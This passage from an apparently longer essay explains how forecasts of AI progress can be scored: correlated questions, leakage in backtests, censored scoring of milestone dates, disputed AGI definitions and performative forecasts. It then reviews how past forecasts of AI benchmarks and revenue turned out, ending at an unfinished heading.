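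Paleka and colleagues give the real example of the 2024 US presidential election, which affected many questions about 2025. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one election can affect only one of the tests. For questions about AI, that would mean waiting for several periods of faster and slower progress.

Few questions about long-term risks have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, in which 38 near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. With 38 independent events that each had a 70% chance, a test with 80% power could distinguish a perfect forecaster only from one who was off by about 42 percentage points or more.

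### Giving related questions less weight

Metaculus mentions AI progress as a subject on which a tournament's questions are highly correlated by design. Its remedy in 2024 was to give related questions less weight. Each question in a group of *N* logically related ones had a weight of

log₂(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

Three questions about whether a number will exceed 0, 1 and 2 would each have a weight of 0.5, so together they would count as 1.5 questions. A group of 64 questions, such as one for each team in a basketball tournament, would count as about six. When Metaculus repeated a question, the second version had a weight of a half, the third a third, and so on.

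The formula is a convenient compromise rather than an estimate of the actual correlation. A pair of questions counts as 1.06 questions, which would be right if the correlation were about 0.9, while a group of 64 counts as 5.9, which would be right if it were about 0.16. There is no reason for outcomes in larger groups to be less correlated. Metaculus used its judgment to weight questions that were similar but not logically related, and it accepts that reasonable people could choose different weights.

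Weighting the questions changed some bots' ranks substantially. One bot rose from 13th to 6th when Metaculus applied the weights, mainly because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as one and a half. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. But giving related questions less weight adds no information, and the organiser still has few independent questions.

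### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

The simplest way to reduce noise is to compare two people only on questions they both answered. The earlier figure of 660 questions assumes this. If the forecasters who say 70% and 80% answered different questions, their luck would no longer cancel out, and each would need to answer about 8,600. Karger et al.'s *ForecastBench* originally tested experts and language models on the same 200 questions. That was enough to show that the experts were better than the best model of the time, because the gap was large.

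A paired comparison shows who is more accurate, but not how accurate either person is. Everyone's expected Brier penalty includes the same unknown term, *p*(1 − *p*), which cancels when researchers subtract one score from another. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) calls it "a deep question" whether anyone can estimate a forecaster's absolute error.

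The comparison also depends on which questions both forecasters answered. In Metaculus's 2024 contest, one bot ranked 40th among the bots in September but had the best record against the professionals. The bot had given "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award, and it lost 383 Peer points when the song won. The professionals had not forecast that question, so the paired comparison left out one of the bot's worst mistakes.

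### Adjusting for difficulty

Researchers cannot always use the same questions. A language model released this year cannot make genuine forecasts about last year's events, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe two methods. For questions taken from prediction markets, the market's own Brier penalty measures the difficulty, and ForecastBench subtracts it from the forecaster's penalty. For questions generated from databases, a statistical model treats each penalty as

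forecaster's effect + question's effect + chance

and estimates all the effects together from everyone's scores. ForecastBench then adds a constant so that always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that the adjusted score on a single question can be negative, which is impossible for an ordinary Brier score.

Both methods assume that a better forecaster has the same advantage on every question. But nobody can improve much on a forecast that is already nearly right, as with the crowd that gave an event a 5% chance. A skilled forecaster who receives mostly questions with near-certain answers will therefore look average even after the adjustment.

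The adjustment also requires forecasters to be linked by shared questions, either directly or through other forecasters. Superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions in July 2024, while GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and answered none of the same questions. In late 2025, Bastani and colleagues gave the superforecasters a score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101, but they acknowledged that the comparison relied entirely on other models that linked the two sets of questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also criticizes this reliance, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the result.

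The human sample in that comparison is also small. *The copier line*, a forum post about ForecastBench's code, reports that the superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved database questions, and that each set counts for half of their overall score. On the market questions, their average penalty was 0.0173 lower than the market's. If their forecasts typically differed from the market price by 10 percentage points, the average difference in penalty would have a standard deviation of up to 0.013 by MacKay's formula.

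Item-response models, which psychologists developed for school tests, estimate each person's ability, each question's difficulty, and how well each question separates strong forecasters from weak ones. A question that everyone gets right therefore has little influence on the ranking. Researchers need many forecasters per question to estimate all this. The usual models also assume that one number can describe a person's ability and that, once ability and difficulty are known, results on different questions are independent. A surprise that affects twenty AI questions at once violates the independence assumption.

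### Pooling several tournaments

Combining tournaments provides more questions for measuring skill, but this helps only if skill stays the same from one tournament to the next. In *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*, Wilson and Bash (2025) report quarterly scores for Metaculus's team of top bots against its professional forecasters. The bots averaged −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −8.9 in the fourth and −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025, where a negative score means the professionals did better. Each 95% confidence interval was about 20 points wide, and the one for the fourth quarter included zero.

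Pooling the three results gives about −12.5, with an interval from roughly −18.5 to −6.5. This is much stronger evidence that the professionals were ahead over the period. But the average doesn't show how the gap changed, and the quarterly results are too noisy to show whether the bots were catching up. Pooling is therefore more useful for people whose skill changes slowly than for AI systems that developers replace every few months.

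### Leaked answers and other errors that do not average out

More questions reduce noise, but they do not correct systematic error. Paleka and colleagues focus mainly on backtests, in which researchers ask a language model about past events and try to restrict it to information from before a certain date. Backtests avoid a long wait for results, but the answers can leak to the model.

Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. One dataset included the question of whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. If researchers already know the answer in 2024, it must be "yes", because a "no" would not be certain until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset and at least 10% in another. If a model's average Brier score would otherwise be 0.18, answering 10% of the questions perfectly because of this flaw would improve it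 by about 0.018. In Foresight Arena, it takes 350 predictions to detect an advantage of about that size. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make the false result look more certain.

Questions written from news reports can also give away their answers in another way, because journalists report things that happened more often than things that did not. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one such set of four-choice questions, without giving it any news. It answered up to 80% of later questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It was probably picking up patterns in how the questions were written.

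Search engines can also reveal later events, even when results are limited by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", limiting the results to January to September 2024, and found a page that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October. A model may also know about events after its official training cutoff. Starting the test period at the model's release date is safest, but it leaves fewer resolved questions and favours those that resolve quickly.

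Live questions prevent these leaks, but a model can still copy human forecasts. When ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Its good score was mainly due to the market's accuracy. Foresight Arena avoids this problem by measuring a model's advantage over the market, so a model that copies the market price scores exactly zero.

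Organisers can also record the wrong outcome. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. When such errors occur, a proper rule rewards forecasting the recorded answer rather than the event itself. If 2% of "no" outcomes are recorded as "yes", and vice versa, someone who is certain an event will not happen should report 2%. Under the log score, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.1% loses 6.9 points each time the organiser wrongly records a "yes", and a few such errors can decide the ranking.

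## Scoring a forecast of when an AI milestone will arrive

A forecast that AI will reach some milestone around 2040 can be partly scored long before 2040. Each year that passes without AI reaching the milestone is an outcome, and it counts against anyone who thought arrival that year was likely.

### One year at a time

A forecaster can express a date forecast as a series of yearly hazards. The hazard for a year is the probability that the event happens in that year if it has not happened before. If her hazards are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the probability she gives to arrival in year *n* is

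(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ₋₁) *h*ₙ

The log score takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

ln(1 − *h*₁) + ln(1 − *h*₂) + … + ln(1 − *h*ₙ₋₁) + ln *h*ₙ

The hazard for a year is the probability a forecaster gives to the milestone arriving that year, given that it has not arrived earlier. Under the logarithmic score, each year without the milestone adds the log of one minus that year's hazard to her score, and the year it arrives adds the log of that year's hazard. If the milestone has not arrived yet, her score so far is the sum over the years that have passed.

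Each term is an ordinary log score on the question "Will it happen this year?", so she does best by reporting her honest hazard. The organiser asks that question only if the milestone has not arrived in an earlier year, and the current year's outcome does not affect the question's weight. Paying out every December also removes impatient forecasters' incentive to exaggerate.

Suppose Ada thinks a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not already arrived, and Ben thinks the chance is 3%. Ada thinks it will probably arrive within two years, while Ben's median is about 23 years away. If the milestone does not arrive in the first year, Ada's logarithmic score is ln 0.7, or −0.36, and Ben's is ln 0.97, or −0.03. Ben gave that outcome 0.97/0.7 = 1.39 times as much probability as Ada did, and this ratio grows by the same factor with each further year that the milestone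 does not arrive.

| What happens | Who gave it more probability |
|---|---|
| Arrival in year 1 | Ada, by 10 to 1 |
| Arrival in year 4 | Ada, by 3.8 to 1 |
| Arrival in year 8 | Almost equal |
| No arrival by the end of year 4 | Ben, by 3.7 to 1 |
| No arrival by the end of year 9 | Ben, by 19 to 1 |

About nine years must therefore pass without the milestone before the evidence favours Ben by 20 to 1, while an arrival in the first year favours Ada by 10 to 1. Either result could be luck. If Ada's hazards are right, the milestone has a 4% chance of not arriving within nine years. It has a 9% chance of arriving within three years if Ben's are right, and that would favour Ada by at least 5 to 1.

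Ben's lead over Ada does not make him right, either, because after nine years without the milestone, someone who had said 0% every year would be ahead of him by 1.3 to 1.

The score also doesn't measure the forecasts for later years. Suppose Cara gives 3% a year for nine years and 60% a year after that. At the end of year nine, she and Ben have identical scores, although she now expects the milestone almost immediately and he still expects to wait decades. If the milestone arrives in year one instead, nobody can test Ada's 30% for year five. To judge the later forecasts by the early scores, a reader must assume that whoever was right about the early years will also be right about the later ones.

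### When scoring stops before the event

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know each of these patients lived past a certain date, but not how much longer. Statisticians call these cases censored, and the branch of statistics that deals with them is survival analysis.

If the event happened before the cutoff, the censored log score is the log of the probability density the forecaster gave to the date it happened. If it did not, the score is the log of the total probability she gave to all later dates. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that this score is proper if the cutoff is independent of the event's timing, given what the forecaster knows. For any fixed cutoff, it is the log score on a question whose options are every date up to the cutoff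 and "later". The yearly sum for Ada and Ben is the same score with time divided into years.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extends this to other rules. The method first censors the forecast the same way as the data, by combining all the probability beyond the cutoff, and then applies an ordinary proper rule. The resulting rule is proper, but it can be strictly proper only over dates that the data can reveal, so a forecaster can redistribute her probability beyond the cutoff without changing her score.

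Several popular survival measures are improper. One is a version of the CRPS that stops adding up errors at the cutoff if the event has not happened by then, but continues past the cutoff if it has. Dates after the cutoff count only when the event happened before it, and the correct cumulative probability for those dates is then 100%. If Ben knows that the cutoff is in ten years, he minimizes his expected penalty by reporting his honest curve until just before the cutoff and then jumping to 100%, although he believes there is only a 26% chance of arrival by then. In an example by Rindt and colleagues, a false forecast gets a penalty of 1.65 and the true one gets 3.88. Jonkers and colleagues solve the problem by stopping the sum at the cutoff in both cases.

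Another popular metric, the concordance index, measures only whether a forecaster put cases in the right order. Someone who ranked ten AI milestones correctly could score very well on it while giving all ten far too little chance of arriving soon. *Position* (2025) argues against relying on it.

The censored log score needs care when forecasters report probabilities in coarse steps, because its simple form assumes short time intervals, as Yanagisawa (2023) shows in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*. If an organiser collects yearly probabilities but scores them on 30 June, the simple form treats the whole year as having passed without the milestone and deducts about twice as much from Ada's score as it should. An exact correction would require knowing the true probabilities. Yanagisawa's experiments suggest using more than 16 intervals, but an organiser can avoid the problem by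 scoring at the end of the year.

Metaculus uses the same principle for dates beyond a question's range. If the answer falls after the upper bound, the site scores only the total probability the forecaster put after that bound, as on a yes/no question. This is the censored log score with the upper bound as the cutoff.

An upper bound on the arrival date is useful for scoring only if it is reasonably close. The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has an upper bound of 2200. In August 2025, its forecasters had a median of April 2027 and put 2.3% of their probability beyond 2200. Metaculus scores a question only when it resolves, so forecasters have received no points for the years that have passed without such a system.

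Forecasters would not earn much if the system arrived, either. The site scores the time after an early resolution as zero, and this question is scheduled to run for 180 years. If the system arrived in April 2027, only 4% of the time being averaged would fall before the arrival. The best possible Baseline score on a date question is +183, so even a perfect forecast held from the first day would earn only about +7. A series of questions with deadlines a few years apart would give forecasters useful scores much sooner.

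### Grading only the milestones that have arrived

People often judge old predictions by looking at milestones that have since been reached. This favours forecasters who predicted early arrival, even if most of their predictions were wrong.

Suppose Ada and Ben make their usual forecasts about 100 unrelated milestones, and Ben is right that each has a 3% chance of arriving per year. After five years, about 14 will have arrived.

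| Milestones scored | Expected lead in total log score |
|---|---|
| The 14 that arrived | Ada, by 24 points |
| The 86 that did not | Ben, by 140 points |
| All 100 | Ben, by about 116 points |

Ada beats Ben on all 14, because her forecast gave any arrival date within five years a higher probability than his did. Ben's median dates were about 20 years later than the actual dates on average, even though his probabilities were perfect.

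If Ben knew that only milestones that arrive would be graded, he should forecast that every milestone is certain to arrive within five years, with about a 20% chance for each year, because that is what he believes about the milestones that will be graded.

The same bias can affect a more sophisticated score, the survival Brier score. It leaves out cases that researchers lost track of before the date being scored, and gives the others more weight to compensate. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) show in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* that it can still reward forecasts of early arrival. In their formula, a case adds nothing to the score if neither the event nor a cutoff ever comes. Suppose 30 out of 100 milestones arrive within ten years and 20 others never get any recorded ending. The forecast that scores best is then 30/80, or 37.5%, instead of 30%. They also prove that the censored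 log score can fail for a similar reason, although it behaved properly in their simulations.

A critic can also create the opposite bias by collecting only predictions whose deadlines passed without the event, which makes people who predicted late arrival look more accurate than they are. An organiser can avoid both biases by fixing the list of milestones and the scoring date in advance, then scoring every milestone on the list.

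### Definitions that fit the letter but not the spirit

All of this assumes that people can agree whether a milestone has arrived. For artificial general intelligence, or AGI, they often cannot. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an older version of the "weakly general" question, and it requires a single system to pass four tests:

- It must reliably pass a Turing test good enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, which means convincing judges that it is human.
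- It must score at least 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding.
- It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam.
- It must learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs, or it could do most jobs without ever being tested on *Montezuma's Revenge*. On Manifold, a play-money betting site, one trader bet against "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 because of the game and the requirement for a single system (Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*). The forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest requirement because it is the only adversarial one.

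These are sensible ways to forecast the resolution, but they make the forecast less useful to a planner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a capable enough system will exist by 2030, and a 70% chance that, if it does, someone will show it passing the tests in time. A proper rule rewards her for reporting 42%, and a planner who reads that as her forecast of the capability will underestimate the probability she gives it by 18 percentage points.

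Metaculus also has a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), whose median forecast in February 2025 was April 2030. A system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges actively try to expose the machine (Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*). Even so, in April 2026 traders in a very small Manifold market put the chance that this definition would prove too weak at 76% (Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*). The market's creator will decide the outcome, so the traders are forecasting one person's opinion.

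A public dispute in September 2026 over whether AGI had arrived showed how much depends on the definition. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on "about this time" as the moment AGI was created (Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived but, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), did not define it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage (Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026)).

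OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company's launch materials did not formally claim that Astra was AGI. The older Metaculus text accepts a developer's "confident credible statement" that the system can pass the four tests, but Brockman did not say that in his remark. If people disagree, the question's author and two experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

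The ruling could greatly affect a forecaster's record. If 2026 were the first year of Ada and Ben's forecasts about AGI, a ruling that Astra qualified would favour Ada by 10 to 1, while a ruling that it did not would favour Ben by 1.39 to 1 for a full quiet year. The two results differ by a factor of about 14, which is about how far eight quiet years would shift the odds towards Ben.

A numerical test can also be ambiguous. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with another harness that let it keep its own reasoning between moves. A question about whether any AI will pass 90% could therefore resolve either way unless its author names the harness. The author should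 also specify which published version of the results counts, because ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

Precise wording reduces these disputes but makes it easier for a system to meet the definition without being what people had in mind. A panel of judges can consider what a question was meant to ask, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's decision. Asking about several narrow milestones reduces the damage from any one bad definition.

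### Catastrophes after which no one collects

Some people think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If it did, there might be nobody left to award points, or the points might no longer matter. A forecaster who cares about her score therefore has a reason to understate the chance that the milestone will arrive.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2035, and a 25% chance that its arrival would lead to a catastrophe that ends the tournament. She then expects to be scored in only three-quarters of the cases where AGI arrives, so the odds she should report are three-quarters of the odds she believes. Under either the log score or the Brier score, she should report 33%. If she thinks the chance of catastrophe after arrival is 50%, she should report 25%. A similar distortion occurs if AGI would make everyone so rich that they valued a prize less.

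A forecast of human extinction can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, so the best-scoring report is always 0%. After 20 years without extinction, someone who honestly gave it a 5% chance each year will trail someone who said 0.1% by a likelihood ratio of 2.7 to 1. Extinction also violates the assumption behind the censored log score, because the event itself determines when scoring stops.

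As a partial remedy, a sceptic could give a forecaster who expects a catastrophe $100 now, and she would repay a larger sum if the deadline passed safely. But the sceptic has to trust her to repay, and she may have spent the money because she expected a catastrophe.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A well-known forecast of early AGI could attract investment and bring AGI closer, or persuade governments to slow development down. Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 if a famous forecaster says 0%, and each percentage point she adds to her forecast raises the true chance by 0.6 points. Only a forecast of 50% matches the true chance it produces. That forecast also has the highest expected penalty under the Brier score, 0.25. If she says 100%, the true chance rises to 80% and her expected penalty falls to 0.20.

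Sometimes no forecast can be correct, because the forecast itself changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which policymakers impose social distancing if a forecast gives a Covid wave more than a 50% chance. Distancing prevents the wave, which is otherwise certain. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true chance 0%, and any other forecast makes it 100%.

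They first show that conditional forecasts can solve this problem. The forecaster states the chance of a wave with distancing (0%) and without it (100%), and both remain correct whatever the policymakers do. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, and nothing else influences both the condition and the outcome. For AI, she might give one forecast of the date if governments limit the training of large models and another if they do not. If her forecast also encouraged a company to spend more on research, each conditional forecast would have to specify that spending too.

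Their second result is an impossibility theorem. Even when correct conditional forecasts exist, the usual proper scoring rules may not reward them, because the forecaster can influence which condition comes true and therefore which of her forecasts is scored. For example, suppose a serious AI accident has a 40% chance if a government adopts a safety rule and a 90% chance if it does not. The government will choose whichever option has the lower forecast.

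If the forecaster is honest, the government adopts the rule and her expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If she falsely says that the chance of an accident with the rule is 95%, the government rejects it. The organiser then scores only her honest forecast of a 90% chance without the rule, and her expected penalty is 0.09. Her false forecast is never scored because its condition was not met, and the country faces a much higher risk of an accident.

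Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to combine the forecaster's proper score with a reward for results the decision-maker wants, such as avoiding an accident. If the organiser gives her 1 point for no accident and subtracts her Brier penalty, she averages 0.36 points if she is honest and 0.01 if she tells the lie.

The other remedy is to score only the distance between her forecast, *q*, and the true probability, *p*. Part of the Brier penalty comes from uncertainty about the event, which is why she preferred the 90% world to the 40% one. If the organiser could observe two independent outcomes under the same conditions, *y*₁ and *y*₂, the product (*q* − *y*₁)(*q* − *y*₂) would average (*q* − *p*)², which excludes that part. This could work for repeated events such as daily traffic, but the first arrival of AGI can happen only once.

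### Can timeline scores be useful?

A sceptic may accept that the censored log score is proper but doubt that it helps with the forecasts people care about most. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and someone who expects it in 2060 may nearly agree about this year. If the first gives it a 2% chance of arriving this year and the second gives it 1%, a year without AGI favours the second by a ratio of only 1.01. At that rate, it would take almost 300 years to reach 20 to 1. Arrival this year would favour the first by only 2 to 1. The score is most informative about forecasters who disagree about the near future, and it can't test disagreements about the 2040s until that decade arrives.

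By the 2040s, the forecasters may have changed their methods several times, so their record from 2026 would be weak evidence of how good their forecasts are at that point. Adding more AI milestones helps little when they are closely correlated. An organiser who wants to score forecasts about the 2040s sooner has to use a substitute for the outcome.

People who favour scoring can reply that the forecasts that call for the most urgent action can also be tested soonest. If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance each year, five years without it would put Ben ahead of that forecaster by 27 to 1. A forecaster who dismisses early arrival and gives this year a 0.1% chance also takes a risk, and would fall behind Ada by 300 to 1 if AGI arrived this year. Narrower milestones can speed up the comparison. If Ada and Ben disagreed in the same way about five unrelated milestones, two years without any arrivals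 would favour Ben by 26 to 1. Related milestones would take longer but still provide some evidence.

These replies are convincing for large disagreements about the next few years, if the milestones are clearly defined and the organiser counts those that fail to arrive. They do not answer the sceptic's point about 2045 and 2060. An organiser could reasonably collect forecasts for the whole period, publish scores for the years that have passed, and state that the forecasts for later years are still untested.

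## How forecasts of AI progress have scored so far

Most AI forecasts that have resolved concern benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and few looked more than three years ahead. Some forecasters gave probabilities, which an organiser can score with a proper scoring rule. Others described what they expected and later graded themselves.

### Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, the Berkeley machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest on Hypermind, a forecasting site that typically pays people under a proper scoring rule. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best AI score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. These were their forecasts for the first deadline, ten months later:

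| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to cause mistakes) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's form limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. AI's 2022 score of 50.3% on MATH was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

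A system called Minerva raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers published the result on the day of the deadline. If they had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) covers the second deadline, for which he had published his own forecasts in July 2022. By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He judged that Metaculus had done about as well as he had, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He ranked Hypermind's forecasters last because, although they did well on MATH, the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution.

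That ranking came from comparing distributions with results by eye, on two benchmarks. The tournament had no questions about 2023, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus expected by then. The results also depended on the rules for each benchmark. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH, but the question did not allow calculators. A Metaculus question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), was due to resolve in August 2025 and was still unresolved in October.

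The tournament's own results arrived in 2025, when 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
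| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every one of these questions. This agrees with Steinhardt's provisional ranking. Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, so the result does not show that experts are better forecasters in general.

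On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

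Individual participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such formulas tend to predict well.

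### One-year forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most of them expected rapid progress. Half thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

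| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
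| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because two errors cancelled. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the score jumped to about 25%. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), this was already above the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards overreacted slightly, and their median was too high.

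More than a third of the people who answered each benchmark question also gave an 80% interval. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of their intervals should contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% did, although the share ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. On revenue, only 58% did. The 684 benchmark intervals were checked against only five results, so they are weaker evidence of good calibration than intervals for 684 separate results would be. Epoch AI also revised one of the five, the OSWorld result, from 66.3% to 72.6%.

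Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a revenue figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The true starting point was about $6.4 billion. But many people expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion would give only $19 billion.

The survey also included yes/no questions on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the survey's organisers resolved all three as "yes". OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, so that question had no answer. Two of the three medians were on the correct side of 50%, but their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. The two correct forecasts were only a little above 50%, so they could not make up for the 30%.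 Three questions are too few to say much about anyone's skill.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, found that her forecasts were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too low for revenue. She had assumed that people usually make the opposite mistakes.

### Early results for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. One question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems, matching the median forecast for 2030, so the 2026 question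 will resolve at 33% or higher.

The median forecast was far too low, but the medians alone are not enough to compute a score. An expert with a median of 14% might have put the chance of a result above 33% at 2% or at 20%, and a proper rule would score those two forecasts very differently. LEAP's experts also disagreed widely, so some probably did much better than the median.

LEAP has also asked its panel to forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* introduces these forecasts, which the panel made in spring 2026. They may be difficult to resolve, because METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

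In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra writes that a similar forecast of hers, made in January about the time horizon for the whole year, already looked too low by early March. She also thought events had disproved her prediction that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but when she checked, the answer was less clear. A forecast that is too low can fail early in the year, while one that is too high may not be proved wrong until December, so a check partway through the year will tend to find forecasts that were too low. Grading only the milestones that have arrived favours people who predicted early dates for the same reason.

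### Grading predictions without probabilities

Much of the public record on AI consists of predictions without probabilities. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, grades its own predictions from the year before. One was that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard. The report counted this as a "hit" because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on one leaderboard for web development. It also noted that the model did not lead overall, so a stricter grader could have called the prediction a miss.

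*Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades each claim in a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Its labels include "wrong", "open" and "pending". The claim that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 is "open" because the deadline has not passed. If Aschenbrenner had given a probability for each year, his forecasts for the years that have passed could already be scored.

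Graders can also be generous when they don't have to compare predictions with a baseline. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, later an OpenAI researcher, published in 2021 about the following five years. The post jokes that he "got it all right" before listing exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat humans at the game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he expected did not happen. Getting so much right was impressive, but without probabilities nobody can calculate how much better he did than other people thinking about AI in 2021. The blog's author also co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario.

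### How the AI 2027 authors graded their scenario

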